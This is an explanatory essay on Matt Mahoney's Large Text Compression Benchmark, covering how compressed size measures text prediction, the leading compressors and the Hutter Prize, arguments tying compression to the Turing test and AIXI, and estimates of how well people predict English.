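# Matt Mahoney's Rationale for the Large Text Compression Benchmark as a Measure of AI

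## What does the benchmark measure, and how does it work?

The Large Text Compression Benchmark is a public ranking of computer programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia without losing any of it. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes data compression software, started it in 2006 and still maintains it. On the ranking's web page, *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, he says the aim is to encourage research in artificial intelligence and in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. A program that can tell which text is likely to come next can store that text in fewer bits, so the size of the compressed file measures how well the program predicts.

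### From prediction to file size

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and an ordinary text file uses eight of them (one byte) for nearly every English character, common or rare. Compression saves space by giving short codes to likely characters and longer codes to unlikely ones, and it is lossless if the original can be recovered exactly. In information theory, the ideal code for a character with probability p is log2(1/p) bits long, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A character that is certain to come next takes no bits, one with even odds takes one bit, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten.

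If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9 to three consecutive characters just before each one appears, encoding them takes 1, 2 and 0.15 bits, or 3.15 bits in all. The average is about 1.05 bits per character (bpc), the usual unit for this kind of result. A lower average means better compression.

A compressor can't store 0.15 of a bit for a single character, so arithmetic coding turns the whole file into one number between 0 and 1. The coder starts with the full range and divides it among all the possible first characters, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the actual first character, divides that share among the possible second characters in the same way, and repeats this to the end of the file. In the example, the first character might get the lower half of the range (0 to 0.5), the second character the second quarter of that (0.125 to 0.25),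 and the third the first nine tenths of what remains (0.125 to 0.2375). The final range is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.1125 wide, and log2(1/0.1125) is 3.15, the same total as before.

Any number inside that range identifies the three characters. One eighth is in the range, and in binary it is 0.001, which takes three digits to store. Mahoney's 2006 essay defending the project, *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (the Rationale, from here on), points out that a code of this kind comes within one bit of the ideal length. That bit is for the entire file, so it is negligible over a billion characters. To get the text back, the decompressor runs the same model, finds which character's share contains the stored number, writes that character out, and repeats with the new character as context. The compressor and decompressor must compute exactly the same probabilities, which is easy enough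 for deterministic programs.

The coding is a solved problem, so how good a compressor is depends on its model. Mahoney's standard example comes from speech recognition. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost alike, so a recognizer can't choose between them by sound alone. It needs a language model, a program that assigns a probability to any string of text, to rate the first phrase far above the second. A text compressor also needs such a model. If the model assigns the first phrase a thousand times the probability of the second, the first gets a code about ten bits shorter.

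### Origins

Mahoney had proposed compression as a test of AI years before the benchmark existed, in "Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence", a poster paper at the 1999 AAAI conference. He claimed that a program that predicts text as well as people do could pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

A contest based on this idea took a while to find backing. In 2004 Mahoney asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a $50,000 prize, and it declined. Jim Bowery (2005) then posted a proposal, *The C-Prize*, to the online discussion group comp.compression, naming Mahoney's poster as one inspiration. Bowery wanted to pay whoever wrote the shortest program that prints a large body of text with no input. He first suggested a terabyte of writing. Mahoney replied that few people had the computing power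 for that and suggested something nearer a gigabyte. Bowery then proposed Wikipedia, and Mahoney liked the choice: "Lots of contributors, lots of topics, high quality."

The benchmark opened the following year, along with a cash prize for compressing the first tenth of the same file. Marcus Hutter, a researcher known for a mathematical theory of ideal intelligent agents, funded the prize.

### The scoring rule

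According to Mahoney's *About the Test Data*, the test file, enwik9, is the first 1,000,000,000 bytes of the 4.8-gigabyte Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006. A smaller file, enwik8, holds the first 100 million bytes. An entry's score is the size of its compressed enwik9 plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor. The table also lists speed and memory use, but they don't affect the ranking. There is no prize money.

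The score includes the size of the decompressor because an entrant could otherwise put a copy of enwik9 inside it and score zero. A large built-in dictionary or a model trained on Wikipedia beforehand would also move information from the compressed file into the program, though less blatantly. A secret test file would be another way to prevent this, but in the Rationale Mahoney prefers public data so that anyone can check a result. Counting the program adds almost nothing to most entries' scores, but it adds a great deal for large language models, whose stored weights can be bigger than enwik9 itself.

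Multiplying a score by eight and dividing by a billion converts it to bits per byte, which for English text is nearly the same as bits per character. The familiar program gzip scores 322,630,796 bytes, or 2.58 bits per byte. When Mahoney updated the ranking on 25 March 2026, it listed 215 programs, and nncp v3.2 was first with 107,261,318 bytes, or 0.858 bits per byte.

That order no longer holds. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a program from Tufa Labs that scored 105,388,353 bytes and ranked second on the benchmark when it was entered on 7 September 2026. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reported that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat that score, though none relies on a neural network alone. The best result is therefore below 0.843 bits per byte.

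| Program | How it works | Total size (bytes) | Bits per byte | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip 1.3.5 | points back to earlier copies of repeated strings | 322,630,796 | 2.58 | under 2 minutes |
| xz 5.2.1 | same idea, with far more memory | 197,368,568 | 1.58 | 1.6 hours |
| durilca'kingsize | predicts from the preceding characters | 127,784,888 | 1.02 | 23 minutes |
| cmix v21 | mixes many small predictors | 108,244,767 | 0.866 | 7.2 days |
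| nncp v3.2 | transformer that learns as it compresses | 107,261,318 | 0.858 | 2.8 days |
| tufazip | transformer with a small head start | 105,388,353 | 0.843 | about a week |

The times come from different machines, so they can be compared only roughly. The 2009 program durilca'kingsize takes less than half an hour. Later programs, some of which use graphics processors and run for days, have made the compressed file about a sixth smaller.

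### Inside the leading programs

The two programs at the top of the March table predict text in quite different ways. Byron Knoll's cmix uses a method called context mixing. It contains many small predictors (2,090 in version 20), each of which uses the preceding text differently. One might use the last two letters, and another the current word and the one before it. Another might find the last place where the same long string occurred and predict the same continuation. Each gives a probability for the next bit, and a small neural network combines these into one, giving more weight to predictors that have been accurate in similar contexts. After every bit, the program adjusts the weights according to what the bit turned out to be. Each predictor captures little of English by itself, but one is often accurate where another is not. Knoll has kept adding to the mixture since 2014, including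 an LSTM (an older kind of neural network for sequences) in 2016, and the score has fallen from about 128.9 million bytes to 108.2 million.

Fabrice Bellard's nncp relies on one large predictor. Bellard's 2019 paper *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* describes the first version, which used an LSTM. Since 2021 the program has used a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which predicts the next symbol by weighing the symbols before it. A preprocessing step first replaces common words and strings with single symbols from a dictionary. Version 3 of the network has about 199 million weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Even at two bytes each, the weights would take up about 400 million bytes, nearly four times nncp's total score.

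The compressed file doesn't need to include the network's weights, because the decompressor can relearn them. The compressor starts with an untrained network, so its first predictions are poor and the opening of the file compresses badly. After each stretch of text, it adjusts the weights to make that text more probable, then moves on to the next stretch with a slightly better network. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and makes the same adjustment after recovering each stretch, so it reproduces the learning step by step. Decompression is slow because it requires training the network all over again.

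Tufazip adds a pretrained starting point to the same scheme. Tommy He trained a small network in advance, compressed it to 4.33 million bytes, and used copies of its two layers to initialize a twelve-layer network with 163 million weights. The 4.33 million bytes count towards the score, so the initialization had to save more than that to improve it.

### The Hutter Prize

None of these three programs could win the Hutter Prize, which now limits entries to 10 gigabytes of memory, 100 gigabytes of disk and roughly 50 hours on the organizers' test machine, with no graphics processor. Unlike the benchmark, the prize also counts the size of the compressor in the total. A new record must beat the old one by at least 1 percent, and the winner receives a share of a nominal €500,000 fund equal to the percentage improvement.

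The contest began with enwik8 and a fund of €50,000. Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards between 2006 and 2017, reducing the record from the 18.3 million bytes of Mahoney's pre-prize entry to 15.3 million. In 2020 Hutter increased the file size, the fund, and the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, explains that ordinary computers had become powerful enough to handle the larger file, and that a billion bytes is about as much non-visual information as a typical adult holds.

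As of June 2026, the latest record listed in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* was 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with fx2-cmix, a slimmed-down relative of cmix, and their 1.59 percent improvement earned €7,950. On the benchmark, where the compressor's size doesn't count, the same program scores 110,351,665. In August, Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, was testing software to help the judges handle a thirtyfold rise in the rate of submissions. One of the new submissions, *cmix-obias*, builds on cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix.

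The two sets of rules reflect a difference of opinion. In the Rationale, Mahoney argues for relaxing the limits on processing and memory as hardware improves, and for limiting only the data. Hutter wants to reward new algorithms rather than whoever can afford the most computing, and he objects to graphics processors in particular because they favour methods that run well on them. Both positions seem reasonable, but they lead to different winners. A large transformer can do well under Mahoney's rules but can hardly compete under Hutter's.

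### Why English Wikipedia?

In the Rationale, Mahoney argues for using Wikipedia because many people have corrected the text and it covers a vast range of knowledge. He acknowledges flaws in the file, which includes XML tags that compress easily, user ID numbers that hardly compress at all, and formatting codes for tables and links that readers never see. The Hutter Prize organizers estimate that about 75 percent of enwik9 is clean text.

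The choice of English was less clear-cut. In 2005 Mahoney had suggested to Bowery a corpus of several languages, to test whether a program could learn language in general without hand-written rules for English. In the Rationale, he grants that such a corpus would also reward programs that learn to translate, since many articles cover the same facts in different languages. But he chose English because a machine doesn't need several languages to pass the Turing test and because English was the most widely used language on the internet and in Wikipedia, and he also admits to being biased.

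The markup has drawn more criticism than the language. Daniel Burfoot, who himself favours judging scientific theories by compression, complained in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) that the markup had diverted entrants from modelling language. The Rationale had already offered a reply of sorts, arguing that compressing text mixed with other data still requires a model of the text, and that the other data is probably easier to model because it follows simpler rules.

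That reply shows that the file can test language modelling, but not that contestants will spend their time on it. The simplicity of markup may well make Burfoot's problem worse, because a byte saved on a table counts for as much as a byte saved by understanding a sentence, and a programmer can write down the rules for tables. The prize winners have done a fair amount of this kind of work on markup. *fx-cmix*, which won in February 2024, added predictors that parse wiki links, web links, tables, lists and templates. Its successor, *fx2-cmix*, added some natural language processing, but also a new transformation for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles.

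Reordering articles is harder to classify. Putting similar articles next to each other helps because a program predicts better just after processing related text, and deciding which articles are similar depends partly on what they are about. Version 19 of cmix, which added this technique among other changes, cut the score by 3.6 percent, far more than most of Knoll's updates.

Burfoot's complaint applies less to nncp, which learns both tags and sentences from the data and has no hand-written rules for tables or templates. But the markup affects every program's score. Most of it takes few bits to encode, so it probably lowers the average. If so, nncp's 0.858 bits per byte overstates how well it predicts ordinary English prose.

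## Why would predicting text as well as a person amount to AI?

Guessing the next word of an article can require grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of the subject. Hutter illustrates this in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* with a Wikipedia passage about web documents from which he removed twelve words. A reader who knows no English could still guess that some of the gaps repeat nearby words. But one gap comes before the word "types" and a list of two types, so filling it requires some idea of counting. Others require the right verb form or a little knowledge of markup languages. A reader who knows more can assign the missing words higher probabilities and so encode them in fewer bits.

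This shows only that intelligence helps with prediction. Mahoney argues the converse, that a program able to predict text perfectly could already hold a conversation like a person.

### From prediction to conversation

In the Rationale, Mahoney starts from the idea that people's speech and writing follow some probability distribution P. Nobody can write P down, but people use it implicitly whenever they find "roses are red" more natural than "roses are rod". P covers strings of any length, including whole dialogues. Suppose a machine can compute P(s) for every string s. Let q be a conversation that ends in a question and a a possible answer, so that qa is the same conversation with the answer added. The probability of the answer, given the question, is then

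P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q).

Suppose the judge asks, "What are roses?" The machine might give the conversation up to that point a probability of one in a billion, and the same conversation followed by "red" a probability of seven in ten billion. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.7. If the machine picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, it will reply "red" 70 percent of the time, and by the definition of P, people will too. The same holds for follow-up questions, because q contains everything that came before, so the judge cannot tell the machine from a person.

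A program that predicts one character at a time can write a reply without listing every possible answer. It draws the first character from its predictions, adds it to the context, draws the second, and so on. A text compressor of the kind in the benchmark already computes these predictions.

Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, so they would answer any question alike. He also assumes that the judge uses P to evaluate answers, so the judge notices any that differ from his own. Mahoney argues that relaxing either assumption only helps the machine. If people differ, the judge expects some variation and may attribute the machine's odd answers to it. If the judge is worse at recognizing natural answers than at producing them, he will miss some of the machine's mistakes.

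The first of these replies overlooks a difficulty. People differ from one another, but each person is fairly consistent. A machine that drew every answer afresh from the whole population might claim to be a nurse in one answer and a retired sailor in the next. The formula accounts for this because q includes the earlier answer, and few people who have just said they are nurses then say they are retired sailors. But the machine then needs correct probabilities for long conversations, which is much harder than predicting well a few words ahead.

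### The stricter claim of 1999

Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, had claimed something stronger, that ideal compression is harder than passing the Turing test. This version gives the human contestant, the machine and the judge separate distributions, L, M and J. An answer x surprises the judge by log2(1/J(x)) bits, and the judge takes the contestant with the less surprising answers to be human. The machine's average surprise is the cross-entropy

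H_J(M) = −Σ M(x) log2 J(x),

and the person's is H_J(L), with L(x) in place of M(x). The machine wins if its figure is lower.

A machine can easily beat a person when the judge has a poor idea of how people answer. Mahoney points out that it can also win when the judge's model of human answers, J, exactly matches the true distribution, L. Suppose people answer "What are roses?" with "red" 70 percent of the time and "flowers" 30 percent. "Red" then surprises the judge by 0.51 bits and "flowers" by 1.74, so a person averages 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or 0.88 bits. A machine that always answers "red" averages 0.51 bits and wins because its answers surprise the judge less.

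The same machine is useless as a compressor because it gives "flowers" a probability of zero, and so has no code for three answers in ten. Assigning 99 percent to "red" and 1 percent to "flowers" makes the file possible to encode, but at an average of 2.0 bits per answer. Only matching the human odds exactly brings the average down to 0.88 bits. A machine can therefore pass this version of the test with a distribution that would prevent ideal compression.

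But the result depends on how the judge decides. Mahoney's judge looks only for answers that a person would be unlikely to give. Another judge might ask twenty questions with the same 70–30 odds and notice that the machine always gives the most likely answer, which a person would do less than once in a thousand tries. A judge who knows how such machines behave would quickly identify this one, and would be harder to fool with answers that don't follow the true distribution.

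### Hutter's ideal agent

The Rationale also gives a second argument, which doesn't involve the Turing test and is based on Hutter's work from 2000 on an idealized agent named AIXI. The agent and its environment take turns sending messages, and the environment includes a numerical reward with each of its messages. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, knowing nothing about the environment in advance except that a computer could simulate it. As Mahoney summarizes the proof, the agent's best strategy is to guess that the environment is run by the shortest program consistent with everything so far. Strictly speaking, AIXI considers every consistent program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so short programs count the most.

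The shortest program that prints a string is also the string's best possible compressed form. In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ, Hutter gives the example of a run of a thousand digits beginning 14159. Someone who sees only random digits can't compress the run or predict the next digit, but someone who recognizes the decimals of π can replace the run with a short program that also gives the next digit.

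But no program can find these shortest programs in general, and Mahoney includes the standard proof. Suppose a program could find, for any string, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A few more lines of code could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest program is at least 10,000 bits long. Those lines would take up far fewer than 10,000 bits, yet they would print a string that no program that short can print.

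Hutter also proved that the problem becomes computable if the environment is limited to time t and space l, but the running time then grows as t × 2^l. If l is only 1,000 bits, 2^l has more than 300 digits.

In *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, Bowery (2006) posted this part of the Rationale to an online discussion of AI. One participant, David Kinny, granted that an agent with exact probabilities for its observations could both maximize its reward and compress the observations optimally. But he considered AIXI's method of searching through all possible programs irrelevant to AI with realistic resources. Mahoney replied that the prize was meant to support "the lesser goal of language modeling", and that he cited the theorem because it helped justify the approach.

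The theorem explains why good prediction and good compression coincide in the limit, and why both matter to an agent. It doesn't imply that a program that makes enwik9 another 1 percent smaller is any closer to AIXI.

AIXI also has to choose actions, which a text compressor never does. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey by Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg, lists a similar criticism of compression tests, that a powerful compressor might not easily turn into a general-purpose AI. The survey objects to other tests based on predicting sequences because success in the real world "requires you to be more than an insightful spectator", and the remark applies equally well to Hutter's own prize. Hutter answers in the FAQ that decision theory can supply the missing part by using the model's predictions to plan. In principle it can, but planning well with limited computing power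 is a hard problem in itself, and compression scores don't measure it.

### Should the exact words count?

Mahoney claims that compression implies AI, but not that AI implies compression. People are the only proof that human-level prediction is possible, yet they can't compress text. Nobody can read a page and write down a short string of bits from which a friend could recover it word for word. Mahoney explains this by splitting compression into two tasks. The first is judging which strings are likely, which people do well. The second is turning those probabilities into codes, which works only if the decompressor can reproduce the probabilities exactly. Computers can do this, but no two people would agree on the numbers, and even one person's estimates shift with learning, forgetting and noise in their neurons. Mahoney's explanation works because arithmetic coding already solves the second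 task, the one people can't do.

A more serious complaint is that people remember the gist of a text and forget its wording. Ben Rudiak-Gould raised it in an online discussion of the prize's announcement, *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (Bowery, 2006). A lossless compressor has to store "every meaningless detail of how the information is presented", and Rudiak-Gould expected those details to take up most of the file. He compared this to physics, where a complete record of past experiments might compress to a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of random noise, and intelligence would do almost nothing to shrink the noise. He thought a fair test would allow lossy compression, with human judges checking a random sample of the restored text for its meaning. He admitted that this would be close to the Loebner Prize, an existing Turing test contest.

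Mahoney uses lossless compression because the results need no judges and leave nothing to argue about. He also thinks that recording the exact wording adds little to the compressed size. If there are 1,000 equally good ways to write a sentence, recording which one the writer chose takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. That is about a tenth of the 100 bits needed for a 100-character sentence at one bit per character, the rough figure for human prediction.

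Ten bits may be too low. If each of the sentence's roughly 18 words had three equally good options, there would be 3^18, or about 390 million, versions, and choosing among them would take 29 bits. Even under that generous assumption, the wording would account for less than a third of the total, so Rudiak-Gould's fear that it would dominate seems exaggerated for text as carefully edited as Wikipedia.

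Mark Waser raised a different objection in 2007 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He accepted that the choice of wording might add few bits to the compressed file, but argued that a program needs far more knowledge to reproduce every possible wording than to handle the meaning alone. Mahoney replied that the statistical language models of the time were all lossless and learned efficiently, and asked whether anyone had a lossy text model that did better. He also challenged Waser to think of a 100-character sentence with 2^50 equivalent versions, the number needed for wording to make up half the information. This challenge addresses Rudiak-Gould's objection better than Waser's, which was about the knowledge the program needs rather than the size of the compressed file.

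Hutter adds in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ that a programmer can turn any lossy compressor into a lossless one by including a table of corrections, which restores the details that the compressor dropped. He says these corrections take up the same space for every contestant, which is true only of details that nobody can predict. Some apparent noise has a pattern. For example, a "y" typed for a "z" suggests a certain keyboard, and so a certain country and perhaps certain topics. A program that found this connection would save a few bits and have learned something real, though not very important.

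In 2023, Ted Chiang revived the comparison with lossy compression in *The New Yorker*, where he likened ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) replied that orange juice concentrate is a better comparison. In this analogy, training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and adding new randomness gives back some version of the original. The analogy also fits the machine in Mahoney's argument, which draws its answers at random from P. A lossless compressor uses the same kind of model, but its file records the original authors' choices.

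### An encyclopedia is not a conversation

P(a|q) is the probability of a reply in dialogue, and enwik9 contains almost no dialogue. Legg and Hutter explain the link between compression and the Turing test by imagining a very large corpus of conversations. A contestant fails the test by producing a sentence that a person would be unlikely to say, so a program that compressed conversations extremely well could identify the sentences to avoid. An encyclopedia contains little that would help a program answer casual questions such as "How was your weekend?" Legg and Hutter instead defend the choice of Wikipedia as a reasonable sample of world knowledge.

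Mahoney believes that a program that compressed enwik9 as well as a person can predict it would solve the problem of building a language model, but he treats collecting the knowledge for a particular use as a separate problem. So the benchmark would test how well a program can learn from a body of text, and the same program could then learn to chat from other text. This position is sensible, but it means that a good score on enwik9 would not by itself show that a program could pass the Turing test.

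The argument also assumes that text alone can teach enough. Mahoney calls this an open question, though he leans towards yes. People learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but a blind person can give the right answer after hearing it from someone else. Some knowledge, such as how to swim or what a particular face looks like, seems to need more than words, but he can't think of a verbal test that would show whether someone lacks it. This is a good defence of a text-only test, and Mahoney leaves vision and robotics out of his claim.

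Another worry is that a machine could pass by looking up stored answers. Bowery (2006) had posted the same prize announcement to a second discussion group, where Kinny dismissed Mahoney's argument as a "humungous lookup table" in disguise. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle had similarly argued against the Turing test that a machine could pass with a huge table and no real intelligence. Mahoney replied that this was the reason for measuring size. A program that searched the web for each question and copied the text that followed would need several terabytes, and the contest rewards replacing that data with something smaller. A stronger reply would be that, at one bit per character, there are about 2^100, or 10^30, plausible strings of 100 characters, so a full table would be too large to store even for short exchanges, and a small program has to work its answers out.

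### Scores short of the optimum

Legg and Hutter present compression as a way to avoid the Turing test's pass-or-fail result, because it gives every program a score. The arguments above concern a perfect predictor, however, and don't address how to rank imperfect ones. In the discussion of Bowery's announcement, Ted Dunning pointed out that statisticians had long known that the compressed size is smallest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. He wrote that "all of the excitement is, of course, before the asymptote kicks in," that is, while the model's probabilities still differ from the true ones.

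Until a program predicts text as well as a person, it can improve its average in ways that have little to do with intelligence. Suppose a text contains a sum once every 10,000 characters, and the answer is a single digit. A program that can't add needs 3.3 bits for each answer, so learning to add would save at most 0.00033 bits per character. If the text also has a comma every 100 characters, saving a tenth of a bit on each comma would lower the average by 0.001 bits per character, three times as much. The benchmark would therefore rank a program that made only the comma improvement above one that learned only to add.

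Mahoney offered some evidence in 1999 that better scores reflect a better grasp of English. He made damaged copies of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* by swapping pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The swaps were reversible and left the information content unchanged. He ran seven compressors on the copies and found that the swaps worsened compression more for the better ones, from which he concluded that they made more use of syntax and meaning. But swapping phrases also puts words together that rarely occur side by side, which would worsen compression even for a program that only tracks neighbouring words. The best of the seven also still needed 1.94 bpc on the undamaged novel, so the experiment provides little evidence about programs near the human level.

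Close to that level, small differences in the average still matter in conversation because they add up. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, analyse a judge who knows exactly how people and the machine write. On average, the judge's evidence grows with the length of the text multiplied by the gap between the two distributions. With a gap of 0.01 bpc, 1,000 characters yield about 10 bits of evidence, enough to turn even odds into 1,000 to 1.

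*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) estimates from an online guessing game that human judges need 5 to 14 times as much text as the ideal judge. The estimate is rough because the game used several language models and Liu had to infer the gap from the likely training cost of one of them. If it is right, a person would need about 1,700 to 4,700 characters to reach odds of 10 to 1 against a machine with a gap of 0.01 bpc, compared with about 330 for the ideal judge.

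Even these figures assume that the gap is about the same in both directions, and it may not be. Compression measures how well the machine predicts what people write, while a judge sees what the machine writes. If a machine answers exactly as people do 99 percent of the time and otherwise produces something no person would say, it needs only 0.0145 extra bits to compress each human answer, or less than 1.5 bits over a hundred answers. But if it gives a hundred answers in a conversation, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will be something no person would say.

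Some researchers accepted the goal but doubted that gradual improvement would reach it. Ben Goertzel, signing as Ben G on the mailing list where Waser and Mahoney argued, did not object to "awesome compression abilities" as a test of AI. But he compared trying to get there by improving existing compressors to trying to reach the moon with better and better pogo sticks. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) described a general problem of this kind and suggested that synergy causes it: the parts of a mind may achieve much more together than any of them does alone, so a half-built mind can score poorly on any test.

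Kinny complained that the contest had no pass mark, so in a sense every working compressor passed. Mahoney conceded in the discussion of Bowery's announcement that he didn't know what level of compression would be enough. The natural pass mark was how well people could predict the same text, but nobody had measured that for Wikipedia. Until someone did, he wrote, the prize could only reward improvements on the best existing programs.

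## How well do people predict text, and have machines caught up?

Mahoney's rough figure of one bit per character for human prediction goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tried to estimate the entropy of English, the lowest average number of bits per character that any predictor could reach. Letter-frequency tables were little help because they stopped at groups of three letters, and much of English's predictability comes from patterns that span whole phrases and sentences. English speakers already have a good sense of what is likely to come next, so Shannon tested how well a person could guess it.

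### Guessing letters

In the Shannon game, a player reads the start of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character until the guess is right. The experimenter records the number of guesses for each character. Shannon used 27 characters, the letters of the alphabet and the space, and took the passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. In the most relevant version, the player knew the preceding 100 characters and could consult a dictionary and frequency tables. Out of 100 characters, the player got 80 on the first guess and 7 on the second. The other 13 took between 4 and 14 guesses.

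Shannon pointed out that the list of guess counts contains the same information as the text. An identical twin who always made the same guesses could recover the passage from the list, for example by taking the fourth guess wherever the list has a 4. The list is also easy to compress because it is mostly ones.

But the guess counts don't show how confident the player was, and the number of bits depends on that. Suppose a player gets 80 percent of characters on the first guess and the rest on the second. If the odds were 80–20 at every character, the average is 0.72 bits per character. The counts would be the same if 60 percent of the characters were certain and the other 40 percent were a toss-up between two letters, but the average would then be only 0.4 bits.

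Shannon proved that these two cases are the extremes. If p_r is the fraction of characters that take r guesses, the entropy H satisfies

Σ r(p_r − p_{r+1}) log2 r ≤ H ≤ Σ p_r log2(1/p_r).

For the 100 trials, the formula gives bounds of 0.65 and 1.24 bpc, close to the 0.6 and 1.3 that Shannon published. The lower bound holds only if the player guesses in the best possible order. Real players don't, so a better predictor could get below it. How well people predict English is therefore a separate question from how predictable English is, although "one bit per character" is often given as the answer to both. Mahoney's argument depends on how well people predict it.

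### Betting on letters

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King tried to remove the uncertainty by having people bet on the next character. Each player divided a stake among the 27 characters, and the shares served as probabilities. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) gives results of 1.29 to 1.90 bpc for twelve players on the Jefferson biography.

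In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney objected that betting is tedious and that people bet too much on unlikely outcomes, as they do when they buy lottery tickets and insurance. This makes their predictions look worse than they are. A player who should be 99 percent sure of a letter but bets only 90 percent on it scores 0.18 bits on average instead of 0.08, and a typical passage has many such easy letters. Ren and colleagues also tried the betting game, but most of their players gave up before the end.

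Mahoney used the guessing game to try to find where the true value lies between Shannon's bounds. For a program, the true value is its compression rate. He had a neural-network compressor, which predicts each character from the previous five, rank all 27 characters from most to least likely. He took the right character's position in the ranking as the number of guesses. On Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the guess counts gave bounds of 1.416 and 2.448 bpc. The program's actual rate was 2.061 bpc, 62.5 percent of the way from the lower bound to the upper.

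That fraction fell as the program learned, from 91 percent on the first 10,000 characters of the novel to 72 percent on the first 100,000. On *Alice in Wonderland* it fell from 86 percent with one character of context to 66 percent with five. Mahoney explains the drop by arguing that under a good model some characters are almost certain and others are very hard to predict, which is further from the upper-bound case, where every position has the same odds. He assumed that the fraction for people is at most 60 percent, which puts Shannon's player at about 1.0 bpc. A hundred trials leave gaps in the counts (no character took exactly three guesses, for example). When Mahoney smoothed the counts, the bounds rose to 0.68 and 1.43 and the estimate to about 1.1.

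The 60 percent figure is an extrapolation from a program that saw five characters to a person who saw a hundred. None of Mahoney's runs gave a fraction that low, and on *Alice* the fraction stopped falling after the fourth character. This may not matter much, since any fraction from 40 to 80 percent would put the unsmoothed estimate between 0.9 and 1.1 bpc. The small sample is a bigger worry. With 100 trials, the 80 percent success rate has a standard error of four percentage points, and according to Ren and colleagues the only player was Shannon's wife.

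Ren and colleagues ran the game on a much larger scale through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. With 100 characters of context, nearly 80 percent of first guesses were right, about the same as in 1951. The lowest upper bound they measured was 1.407 bpc, with about 70 characters of context. They fitted a curve and extended it to unlimited context, which gave an estimate of 1.22 bpc.

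They also found that small samples give figures that are too low, and that a reliable estimate may take a thousand predictions at each context length, ten times as many as Shannon had. But they couldn't check how fluent their players were or stop them from looking up the answers. Since 1.22 bpc comes from the upper bound, the players' true rate was probably somewhat lower. A figure between 1.0 and 1.2 bpc seems fair for people who know the previous hundred or so characters of plain prose.

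### What the human figure applies to

All these estimates are for a 27-character alphabet, while enwik9 also has capitals, punctuation, digits and markup. Capitals and punctuation would raise the human figure. If they add about 0.25 bpc, which is a rough guess, Mahoney's 1.0 becomes 1.25. Markup would lower the figure. Nobody seems to have measured how well people predict enwik9, so we can't tell from nncp's 0.858 bits per byte whether it predicts better than a person.

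A fairer test is text8, 100 million characters of Wikipedia text that Mahoney reduced to the same 27 characters. Ren and colleagues put the best machine result for English in 2019 at 1.08 bpc, apparently on text8. That is within the human range, which suggests that programs already predicted text about as well as people, although the people were tested on newspaper sentences rather than an encyclopedia.

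### The same text for both

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and language models on the same web pages. Sixty players guessed the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and saw the right answer after each guess. The players were right 29 percent of the time, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56 percent of the time. Even a small model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference, as the seven players who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 percent.

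Predicting tokens puts people at a disadvantage because they don't naturally think in word fragments. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

Scoring only the first guess also leaves out the other probabilities, which a compressor needs. In a second experiment, 54 players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the original and one produced by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They said how likely each was, choosing from eleven values between 1 and 99 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated from 1,640 comparisons that people predict worse than GPT-2. Mahoney's objection to betting applies here too. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gap probably comes from people being bad at stating probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. The first experiment is therefore the better evidence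 that machines are ahead, though it gives no figure in bits.

GPT-2 wrote less coherently than people do, even though it seems to have predicted text better. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. A model can also predict better by learning details that don't affect whether a text makes sense, and by knowing more facts than anyone could remember. For example, a newspaper's standard photo caption is easy to predict for a model that has seen thousands of them.

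This casts doubt on Mahoney's claim that a program which predicts text as well as people do could pass the Turing test. One defence is that people's explicit guesses understate what they know about language, as he said of betting. But if no guessing game measures a person's real ability, we can't use the human benchmark to tell when a compressor has reached it.

### Longer passages and unseen text

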